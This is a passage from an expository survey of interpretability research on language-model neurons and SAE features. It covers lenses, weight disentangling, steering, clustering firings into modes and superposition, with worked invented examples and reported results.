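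J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

To read a vector v at layer ℓ, the researcher multiplies it by this average and then by the unembedding:

scores = U · J_ℓ · v

In an invented model, the residual stream has only two entries. The unembedding maps the first to "bridge" and the second to "river", and a neuron writes the vector v = (0, 1). Vocabulary projection gives "river" a score of 1 and "bridge" a score of 0. If later layers respond to v by adding 0.8 to the first entry and subtracting 0.7 from the second, on average, the result is (0.8, 0.3), so according to the J-lens, the neuron promotes "bridge". The two methods would agree if later layers did nothing on average, because J_ℓ would then leave v unchanged. They nearly agree close to the output, where few layers remain.

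Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in a text contribute very noisy Jacobians, which corrupt a plain average. Their J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words and includes an improvement from the R-lens, a variant that computes the Jacobians with a different rule for passing influence backwards through the layers. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

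The J++ lens is still one fixed matrix per layer, so it can't represent an effect that depends on context. If a neuron raised the score of "bank" by 2 in half of all texts and lowered it by 2 in the other half, an accurate average would be zero, and the lens would show no effect on "bank".

The reading also depends on which texts go into the average, a warning Elie repeats throughout *J-space, open models*. Elie is not a specialist and let an AI model run most of the work, so the results are suggestive at best. In the experiments, at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect reached the next token, and only 3% to 6% did in the deepest layers. If that holds generally, a lens reading probably reflects mostly what a unit does to the next prediction, and an effect spread thinly over the following paragraph would be easy to miss.

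### How often does a neuron add two unrelated concepts?

The "John" neuron would be an exception if most output vectors mixed unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap therefore used the J-lens to look for neurons that add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. Such a neuron would be a problem even for someone who looks only at outputs, because each firing would push the model in two unrelated directions. They found such neurons in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

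If that figure is right, much of what earlier researchers called polysemanticity is on the input side, where many situations lead a neuron to make the same contribution. But the figure is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons. It also covers only what a neuron adds at one moment, so a neuron could still promote one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

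The result also depends on what counts as one concept. The "John" neuron contributes the same direction whether "John" means an apostle or a password cracker, so any difference in how the model treats the two has to come from the rest of the residual stream. "Promotes the word 'John'" is therefore a more accurate label for this neuron than any description of a person or a program. Someone who thinks of concepts as meanings could still say that the neuron serves two concepts, and that a method which reads vectors as words is bound to merge two meanings with the same spelling.

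Shone and Dunlap checked their readings by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. In the second test, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This bears on an old worry that each layer might represent meaning differently. If so, a vector that means "John" in layer 28 could mean something else in layer 15, and researchers would have to interpret vectors separately for every layer.

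Elie compared the J-lens directions for 4,096 common tokens between layers of a small Qwen model and found a compatible pattern, in which the layers formed a long middle block with a shorter block at each end. However, the measure ignores rotation, so two layers could score as identical while using different directions for "John". Moving an output vector from one layer to another is a better test of whether they use the same direction.

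Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact. Switching off (ablating) a single neuron that adds "John" may therefore leave the answer unchanged.

### Splitting one neuron's weights into several concepts

Vocabulary projection can produce a list that mixes words from several topics. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that separates such mixtures using only the model's weights.

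The method relies on the shape of the scores. When a vector strongly promotes one concept, a small number of tokens get extreme scores and the rest stay near zero. A statistic called kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here z is each token's score, μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose 50 tokens out of 100,000 have a score of 20, while the rest follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The kurtosis is then about 58, because the fourth power gives those 50 tokens much more weight.

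Avrahamy and colleagues checked this idea on neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers, and in OLMo-7B the figure was 95%.

Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a nearby vector v whose scores have high kurtosis. It does so by minimizing

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v)

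where cos(w, v) is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, and λ sets the balance between a sharp list of words and closeness to the original. Without the second part, the search could wander off to a clean concept that has nothing to do with the neuron. Once it has found a vector, the method masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels. Together they rebuild the direction of the original vector closely, with a cosine above 0.95.

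To test the channels, the team took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in two models and applied ROTATE to the gate vector, one of the two vectors a neuron uses to read its input. A language model described each channel, then wrote examples that matched the description and neutral examples. A channel passed if the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more than the neutral ones. Average scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71 depending on the layer, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for features from existing SAEs and 0.17 to 0.25 for chance. Removing a channel from a neuron's weights selectively disabled the matching activations or, on the output side, the promotion of the matching concept.

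The splitting doesn't require text, but naming the channels does. Each channel's description drew on its top words and its strongest examples in a collection of 2 million tokens.

Fifty channels per neuron don't necessarily contradict the figure of 1% or fewer from Shone and Dunlap, because ROTATE ran for 50 rounds on every vector, regardless of the neuron. Many channels could be variations on one theme or too weak to matter, and in three of the four layers a large share failed the test. But if an output vector does contain two unrelated concepts, the neuron writes both every time it fires, in the same proportion. ROTATE can list the candidates, but a researcher who wants the main role still has to find out which of them later layers use, and how much.

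### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Interventions measure a unit's effect, which projections and lenses only predict. Ablation removes the unit's contribution, and steering increases it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used steering to produce a second kind of description. They held a feature at a high activation on 32 random passages and recorded which token scores changed most.

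The best-known steering experiment, from 2024, used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, notes that features in that study fired on their concepts across languages and in both text and images, and that the bridge feature's neighbors were about San Francisco and California. When researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model's responses constantly mentioned the bridge and even identified the model as the bridge. The feature responded to the bridge and also made the model write about it, so evidence from either its inputs or its effect on the output would have led to the same label.

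The Golden Gate feature made this agreement look normal, and later work suggests that it is unusual. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens at the top of its vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and computed

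P = (1 − r/V) · p

for the best-placed of the 20 tokens, where p is its probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in P. For any token near the top of the ranking the bracket is almost 1, so the score is practically the rise in that token's probability.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.82, because it fires on the word "primary" and its projection lists spellings of "primary". Its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering had no noticeable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in its input. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its projection lists forms of "hair", and moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

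Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect what the model writes. They scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma models on both roles, and features rarely scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in between both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both tended to produce words that go with their concept instead of the concept itself. For example, one feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

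These scores can make the division look sharper than it is. The "primary" feature does affect the output, as "school school school" shows, but that effect depends on later layers predicting what should follow "primary". Its main role by effect could be to pass on the information that the current word is "primary". The "hair" feature may also have a sensible trigger despite its input score of 0. That score is based only on the token on which the feature fires, so a feature that fires just before "hair", when the model is about to write it, would score 0.

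The distinction matters in practice because people usually choose features for steering by what activates them. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, the average number of relevant words in each steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Part of that gain is circular, because a word counted as relevant if it was among the same 20 tokens that defined the output score. A fairer test used AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model rates whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to AxBench's published scores for SAEs, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores. In AxBench's published results, prompting the model instead of steering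 it scored about 1.07.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behavior does not give the best steering. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute, and found that these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods do.

### Effects that depend on the prompt

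Even the output vector can be misleading when read without its context. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both fire when a model reads the question "What is the color of grass?". Both also fire strongly on examples about green in computer code, and vocabulary projection gives words for green for both. Inhibiting one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

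The two features influence different later features. The one that mattered was connected to features for naming colors in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was connected to features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. So the team asked the model for the hex value of green, and inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

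The second feature affects the output only on prompts that call for it, so a single ablation on the grass question would have suggested that it does nothing. Average loss over ordinary text could mislead in the same way, because requests for hex codes may be so rare that the feature's effect disappears. To find the right prompt, researchers needed some idea of what the feature was for, which they got here from its connections. Researchers can also use such connections to sort a unit's firings into groups.

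To see whether this works more widely, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike but of which only one changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On their scale 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random guessing would give 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
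|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and vocabulary projection | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Strong examples were barely better than guessing, and vocabulary projection added almost nothing. The team had deliberately grouped features that these two methods fail to tell apart, so the table doesn't show how the methods do on typical features. Ten groups is also a small sample. Still, the result is a good reason to test a label on more than one prompt, especially when several units would get the same label.

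### How hard to push

The strength of an intervention can change its result as much as the prompt does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task and, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated one. The first result shows that a vector's effect at one strength may not hold at another. Neither result shows that ordinary neurons behave this way, because the vectors were trained to do so.

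Many steering experiments use strengths far beyond anything a unit reaches by itself. The Neuron Persona Library pushed each neuron in Qwen3-8B up and down and asked the model "Who are you?" Pushing up one neuron in layer 7 made the model answer "I am a smallpox virus." Each push added a vector between 0.5 and 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that neuron's layer. By layer 7, that stream already combines the token's original vector with the outputs of several attention blocks and more than 80,000 neurons.

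In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Of 580 clear cases, 536 came out the same in the library's reruns, which used different batches, so these replies were not just noise. But a repeatable reply doesn't necessarily show what the neuron does in normal use. The smallpox reply is a good reason to check whether that neuron fires on text about disease. If it doesn't, the reply probably reflects how later layers handle an enormous vector that they never receive in practice.

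A more informative experiment raises the neuron's activation in small steps, staying within the range it reaches on real text. If "John" becomes steadily more likely over that range, the result supports the label "promotes 'John'", even if an increase ten times larger makes the model produce text about something else. Researchers can then ablate the neuron on texts where it normally fires to see whether the model's output depends on it there.

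## Are a unit's different responses one role or several?

A neuron that fires on suspension bridges, on talk of bridging a divide and on dental work might have three roles or only one. Researchers usually try to find out by sorting the neuron's firings into groups. Older methods compare the texts or images that make it fire. Newer ones compare which other neurons caused each firing and which ones were affected by it.

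### Grouping by similar inputs

In image models, a common way to show what a neuron detects is to start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. This gives one picture per neuron, often an unreadable blend if the neuron responds to several kinds of image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) gave the example of a grocery store neuron that responds to both storefronts and rows of fruit and vegetables. They grouped the images that activate a neuron according to how the network represents them, then started each picture from the average of a few images in one group. For the grocery store neuron, this gave separate pictures of storefronts and produce.

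Those two groups look nothing alike, but both belong to grocery stores, so several clusters don't necessarily mean several roles. Later work on image models follows the same basic plan. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) crops each image to the region where the neuron responds most, clusters the crops, and forms one hypothesis about the neuron's function for each cluster.

Two inputs can also resemble each other in ways that the neuron ignores. To deal with this, Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, compared only what the neuron reads. The study used GPT-2 Small, whose neurons have a single reading vector r. If h is the vector that reaches the neuron, the neuron embedding e has the entries

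eᵢ = hᵢ · rᵢ

The entries of e add up to the dot product that determines whether the neuron fires. The distance between two firings is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

In an invented example with three entries, r = (1, 1, 0), so the third entry doesn't affect the neuron. One text gives h = (3, 0, 5) and another gives h = (0, 3, 5). Both produce an input of 3. The two h vectors are only 0.26 apart because they share a large third entry, but the embeddings (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) are 1 apart. Foote merged groups of firings until the distance between them exceeded 0.5. That rule would merge these two texts if we compared h, but not if we compared e.

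When Foote switched from h to e, the typical distance within a cluster across GPT-2 Small fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the distance between clusters rose from 0.63 to 0.73. One neuron in the seventh layer had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Such related but distinct behaviors were quite common. In another neuron, one behavior outnumbered another by almost 50 to 1, and someone reading the neuron's top examples would probably have stopped before reaching the rarer one.

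Even the clustering can miss such cases. Foote kept at most 100 examples per neuron, each with an activation of at least 75% of the neuron's maximum. If a use accounts for one in 500 firings above that threshold, a random sample of 100 would miss it about four times in five. A use that produces only weaker firings would never appear.

Multiplying entry by entry is also technically questionable, because the individual entries of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave the model's behavior exactly the same, but it would change the neuron embeddings and might change the clusters.

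### PRISM and the problem of a fixed number

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) went back to comparing whole texts, but used many more of them and wrote a description for each group. For every unit, they took 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of its activations. They used a sentence encoder to turn each excerpt into a vector representing its meaning, then divided the vectors into five clusters with a standard algorithm. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read the 20 excerpts in each cluster that activated the unit most strongly, with the most active words in brackets, and summarized what they had in common.

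The number of clusters is always five, so it can't show how many roles a unit has. Kopf and colleagues therefore measured how similar the five descriptions are to one another, and treated a low average similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. Earlier work had classed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but its descriptions included "Indefinite articles" and "Quantities, specifically numbers, and time periods", which Kopf and colleagues count as distinct concepts. A grammarian might group these two descriptions together, because "a" and "an" also indicate quantity.

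A second score, the AUC, tests whether a description is accurate. A language model writes ten texts that fit the description, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen one activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control text. A useless description should score about 0.5. The table gives the AUC for PRISM and for an older method that writes one description per unit. For GPT-2 XL, the older method comes from the 2023 project that used GPT-4. For the other models, it is the method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues that combines input and output evidence.

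| Units | Older method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| SAE features, GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features, Gemma 2 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM has a clear lead only in the last column, and only for neurons. That column also favors PRISM, which gets five attempts to the older method's one. With ten texts per description, scores vary a good deal by chance. If all five descriptions of a neuron were worthless, the best of them would still score about 0.61 on average. The 0.85 is far above that, but the 0.71 for Llama is much less impressive than it looks next to 0.55. PRISM's average description is no better than the older method's single one, which suggests that many of the five describe groups that have little to do with what the neuron responds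 to.

Part of the reason is probably that five clusters are too many for some units. When Kopf and colleagues increased the number, the best description improved but the average one got worse, because the extra clusters split coherent patterns. Another likely reason is that they ranked 512-token excerpts by the unit's mean activation, so an excerpt where the unit fires strongly on a single word can rank below one where it fires weakly throughout.

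Letting the number of groups vary doesn't solve the problem. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one broad description of a neuron from its strongest examples, break it into single conditions, and cluster those conditions by meaning. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups, depending on the layer, while neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5. Llama's neurons may have twice as many roles, but because the method groups conditions in a written description rather than firings, a longer list of conditions could also raise the count without any change in the neuron. The count also gives a condition that covers half of the firings the same weight as one that covers a handful.

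Results can also depend heavily on the number of examples. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) ranked the neurons of an image model by how clearly their top image patches separate into groups. One neuron's patches split about 54% to 44% between two visually distinct kinds, while another neuron responded consistently to dog faces. But rankings based on 40 patches per neuron had a correlation of only 0.42 with rankings based on 50, and with 10 patches the correlation fell to 0.21. A single neuron's score is therefore weak evidence of whether it has one role or several.

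### Grouping by what drives the neuron

Any of these methods would probably split the "John" neuron's firings into two groups, because none of them measures the neuron's effect on the output. To measure that effect, researchers have to look at the computation around the neuron.

One way to tell whether a neuron has one role or several is to compare the inputs that make it fire. Each time the neuron fires, *DUNE* (2026) records how much every unit in the previous layer contributed to the neuron's input. It rescales these records to the same overall magnitude, clusters them by which units contributed rather than how strongly, and treats each cluster as one concept. This assumes that different concepts activate the same neuron through different upstream circuits.

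It seems reasonable to count responses with the same upstream inputs as one concept, but different inputs don't necessarily mean different concepts. A bridge neuron could receive its input from one set of neurons in English text and another in French text, and still do the same thing in both. Grouping responses by their inputs would count this as two concepts.

A fuller account of a unit's role needs to cover both what makes the unit fire and what its firing causes. *ADAG* (2026) labels clusters of neurons using two descriptions, one of the input tokens that activate a cluster and one of the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The labeling model's instructions give the example of a cluster that responds mainly to "Dallas" and promotes "Texas" and Texan cities. Its label should be "Texas", which describes the cluster's effect rather than its trigger.

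### How attribution traces a firing

Tracing causes and consequences one ablation at a time would take far too long, because a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons and each ablation requires a separate run. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. Arora and colleagues worked out how to do this accurately for individual neurons, using sentences that require subject-verb agreement.

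After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the score for "are" minus the score for "is". The method compares this prompt with a near twin, "The parent", and computes for each neuron

attribution = (v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

where v is the neuron's activation on the original prompt and v′ its activation on the twin. The derivative ∂m/∂v gives the change in m for a tiny change in v, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron.

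Derivatives can be inaccurate for changes that aren't tiny. If a later neuron's gate is almost shut, a small push has no effect on it, but a larger push might open it. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the derivative over several steps between v′ and v. In this study, it took ten backward passes and made neurons look somewhat less sparse than SAE features.

A method called RelP closed that gap with one pass. It treats the model as linear around a given prompt by fixing three quantities at their values on that prompt: the attention weights, the factor that rescales the residual stream, and the part of SiLU that varies between 0 and 1. Where two quantities multiply each other, RelP halves the derivative.

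Suppose a gated neuron has g·x = 4 and u·x = 3, which gives an activation of about 11.8. RelP gives each of the two readings half of that as credit, 5.9, so the total equals the activation. Without the halving, each would get the full 11.8, and the total would be twice the activation. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the network, so the credit for each reading can be divided among the earlier neurons that contributed to it. Repeating this gives the strength of the connection from any earlier neuron to this one on this particular text.

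To check the method, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of prompts and kept only the highest-ranking ones. They set all the others to their average activations, ran the unmodified model on 40 new pairs, and computed

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_circuit is the value of m with only the chosen neurons intact, m_none its value when every neuron is ablated, and m_full its value in the complete model. A faithfulness of 1 means that the chosen neurons reproduce the model's preference by themselves. The team also ablated only those neurons, which should bring the same fraction down to 0. About 200 neurons came close to passing both tests, on average over four sentence patterns. One of these patterns puts a second noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

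An earlier comparison using integrated gradients found that circuits built from entries of the MLP blocks' output vectors need about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is because the network applies SiLU to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons special in a way that the entries of an output vector are not. If so, a trace through neurons should avoid the doubt about rotation that affects neuron embeddings.

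Ordinary text rarely comes with a nearly identical version to compare it with, so the team repeated the experiment with v′ set to zero and reached the same conclusions. They also traced a task with an intermediate step, naming the capital of the state a given city is in. Small sets of neurons carried out steps such as identifying the city's state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

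These tests show that the 200 chosen neurons are enough as a group, but not that each connection strength is accurate. Overestimating one neuron's strength and underestimating its neighbor's would hardly affect faithfulness, as long as both neurons were chosen. But clustering a single neuron's firings by their connections relies on those individual strengths.

### Modes

Tigges and colleagues apply this kind of tracing to one neuron at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, concentrating on the strong firings that the model depends on most. For each firing, they trace a small circuit of the upstream neurons that drove it and the downstream neurons that used its output. They identify what each circuit computes and then cluster the circuits into modes, so each mode is a group of firings with the same causes and effects inside the network.

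Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that outweighs all the others in causal importance. When several modes matter, there are only a few. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Because a neuron with one dominant mode can still have others, the result is mainly evidence that most neurons have a main role, and much weaker evidence that they lack secondary uses.

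Weighting a unit's modes by their causal importance can change which one counts as dominant. The invented bridge unit fires mostly on figurative talk about connection, but physical bridges account for 89% of its effect on the loss. If each kind of text forms its own mode, the unit has one dominant mode and two minor ones, and dental work is a mode with no measured importance.

One real neuron responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", and tornadoes are fairly common on Colorado's eastern plains, so there are at least two plausible reasons for them to share a neuron. A list of the texts on which the neuron fires would be the same in both cases, but tracing which other neurons drive the tornado firings could help to choose between them. The shared letters are the more likely link if those neurons respond to spelling, and geography is more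 likely if they respond to weather and places in the American West.

The neuron adds the same output vector in both modes if its activation has the same sign, so the rest of the network has to use other information to distinguish a tornado from a state. Two of the circuits that Tigges and colleagues traced concern this problem. A gated neuron in a later layer could solve it easily because it multiplies two readings. One reading could detect the Colorado neuron's output, and the other could detect signs that the text is about a place. This later neuron would respond strongly in an article about Denver and hardly at all in a storm report. Another later neuron, whose gate opens for weather, could use the same output in the storm report.

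A mode requires shared causes as well as shared effects, so the "John" neuron might well have two modes, one for software and one for scripture. But if its main role is whatever it contributes to the output, both modes serve the same role. Counting modes will therefore tend to overstate the number of roles for neurons like this one.

The opposite error is also possible, because clustering can find tidy groups in almost anything, just as annotators found patterns in BERT's random directions. A random direction mixes thousands of neurons, so it should have many modes, none of which dominates. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline. Their case depends on how far neurons differ from that baseline, because a dominant mode in most neurons would mean little if most random directions had one too.

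The choice of text also matters because a mode that never occurs in the sample can't appear in the results. Replying on the forum LessWrong in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked what prompts and documents the study used and suggested trying it on unusual ones, including gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. These are cases where people most want to know what a model is doing, and a neuron with one mode in ordinary text could easily have another there.

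The type of model might also make neurons look simpler than they are. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. inneratom-ai found that in two other models of this type, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router's sorting. If a router sends a group of neurons mostly legal text, researchers rarely see how those neurons would respond to recipes. The same check has not been done on the Qwen model, and its router depends much less on which token it is handling, so the effect there may be smaller.

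### What happens when the cut-off moves

Every clustering method needs a rule for when two groups are close enough to merge. Suppose that a researcher traces the bridge unit's firings and computes the distance between the average circuits for each kind of text. Physical and figurative bridges are 0.4 apart, physical and dental bridges 0.6, and figurative and dental bridges 0.8. (These numbers are invented too.) If groups merge when their average distance is below the cut-off, the results are:

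| Cut-off | Modes | Largest mode's share of the effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Physical, figurative, dental | 89% |
| 0.5 | Physical with figurative, dental | 100% |
| 0.75 | All three together | 100% |

The number of modes goes from three to one, but the largest mode always accounts for at least 89% of the effect. So a claim that a neuron has one dominant mode can be much more robust than a claim about how many modes it has.

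This only works when one of the groups already accounts for a large share of the effect before any merging. If two groups had 54% and 44% of the effect, a slightly looser cut-off would make a neuron with two roles look like it had one. Ten groups with 10% each could merge into a single "dominant" mode that exists only because of the cut-off. Foote's method helps because it produces a full tree of merges instead of one set of clusters, so a researcher can see whether the main branch stays together over a wide range of cut-offs or splits as soon as the cut-off gets stricter.

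Some neurons' responses may not fall into separate groups. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, each adding a certain amount to its activation, instead of giving it a single label. This suits a neuron whose responses weaken gradually, like the one for Donald Trump. A clustering algorithm would split that neuron's responses somewhere between Mike Pence and a politician who barely knew Trump, and the dividing point would depend more on the algorithm than on the neuron.

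### Who decides that two modes are related?

Even when a unit's modes are stable, someone has to judge whether they belong together. In PRISM, a sentence-embedding model makes that judgment by comparing descriptions. Cammarata's estimate for neuron poles distinguishes one main job from two related jobs, but Cammarata says the exact figures depend on what one counts as "one thing". For example, closely related idioms in two languages could count once or twice.

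Psychologists in the 1980s faced a similar problem in explaining what makes a category coherent. In *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence*, Murphy and Medin (1985) argued that similarity among members, a common explanation at the time, isn't enough, because any two things are alike in countless ways. Plums and lawnmowers, for instance, both weigh less than ten tons. Similarity is useful only once we know which properties matter, and that knowledge comes from our theories about how things work. If a man jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed, we might conclude that he is drunk because that explains what he did, even though jumping into pools isn't a typical property of drunk people.

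Tigges and colleagues cite this work to support their focus on computation. The circuit around a neuron serves as the theory, since it determines which similarities between two texts matter to the network. A sentence encoder lacks this information because it was built to compare the meanings of texts, and two texts with very different meanings may be followed by the same word.

But the argument also applies to circuits. Two circuits can share most of their upstream neurons but few of their downstream ones, or share only weak connections and differ in the strongest. Any measure of distance between circuits has to weigh these differences, and a researcher chooses the weights. The choice is less arbitrary than it is for texts because an experiment can test it. If two modes do the same job, the neuron's firings in both should affect the same later neurons, and ablating the neuron should change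 the output in the same way in both.

Cammarata thinks that little in interpretability depends on exactly what counts as one thing, and that it matters much more why different things share a neuron. That may be right when the result is a single percentage, but the grouping matters to someone who wants to change the model. A developer who ablates the Colorado neuron to stop a model from mentioning the state could also damage the model's storm reports, and wouldn't know to expect this from a label that had merged the rare mode into the common one.

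## Where do secondary uses come from?

The Colorado neuron's apparent response to tornadoes has at least three possible explanations. The network may have had too few neurons to give each concept its own, so training put tornadoes on a neuron where sharing would harm performance least. Or the neuron may have responded to one of the two first and later to the other because they share something, such as the letters "ado". Or the researchers' tools may be misleading, and the two responses are either one concept or a by-product of the method.

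Where a neuron's secondary uses come from affects how much researchers can learn from its label. If the network put two unrelated concepts into one neuron, no single label will cover both. But if each new use developed from an earlier one, a researcher who knows the main role has some idea of where to look for the others.

### Packing

Superposition is the packing explanation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show when it pays off. The input is a list x of invented concepts. Each concept is either absent (zero) or has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

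h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. The smallest case has two concepts, and h is a single number. With W = [1, 0], the network stores only the first concept. With W = [1, −1], h equals x₁ − x₂, so the first concept raises h and the second lowers it.

With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, an input of (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and comes back as (0.8, 0). An input of (0, 0.5) gives h = −0.5 and comes back as (0, 0.5), because the second output flips the sign and ReLU sets the first to zero. Sharing fails only when both concepts are present. An input of (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and comes back as (0.3, 0), so both values are wrong by 0.5.

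Suppose the two concepts are equally important and occur independently, each with probability p. If they share h, the total squared error is p²/3 on average. If the network stores only the first concept and always outputs the average value for the second, the average error is p/3 − p²/4.

| How often each concept is present | Error if the second is ignored | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
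| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Sharing is about 100 times better when each of two concepts is present 1% of the time, but four times worse when both are always present. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained, which switched abruptly to sharing as concepts became rarer. Without ReLU, sharing was never better.

Larger networks learn more complex arrangements. For example, five equally rare concepts form a regular pentagon when h has two numbers. If each concept's vector has length 1, a concept at full strength adds about 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbors and subtracts about 0.81 from those of the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative b can remove the small positive ones.

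The entries of h are not really neurons, because rotating h and adjusting W to match would not change the output. In another version, Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to h as well, which makes each entry a proper neuron. With ten concepts and five neurons, most neurons represented one concept when concepts were common and several when they were rare, and the same network could contain both kinds of neuron. But the extra ReLU does not improve this version's performance, and the trained network uses it as little as possible, so it is unclear how much of this result carries over to real models.

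The toy networks tend to pack together concepts that never co-occur. They keep concepts that usually co-occur separate if there is room, and otherwise merge them into a kind of average. A neuron's grouping of concepts would therefore at least reflect which ones rarely co-occur, so Cammarata slightly overstates the case in describing superposition as a theory on which the grouping reveals almost nothing. However, co-occurrence is the only way toy concepts can resemble one another. The toy data has nothing like two kinds of car, for which a real image model can use the same wheel detector.

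The toy networks also returned to the [1, −1] arrangement under a wide range of conditions. A gated neuron could do the same by using its positive pole for one concept and its negative pole for an unrelated one. Neither Cammarata's 90% estimate nor Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% or fewer rules out this simplest form of packing. Such a neuron would be counted as two clean poles in the first, and it would not be included in the second, which is for concepts added at the same moment.

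Two unrelated uses don't prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes overlapping combinations impossible. Individual neurons could still be polysemantic, for the same reason as in their one-neuron example.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known real example of a neuron with unrelated uses comes from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that a neuron they called 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that it detects a property these share, because adjusting an image's pixels to activate the neuron as strongly as possible produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which seemed far too specific.

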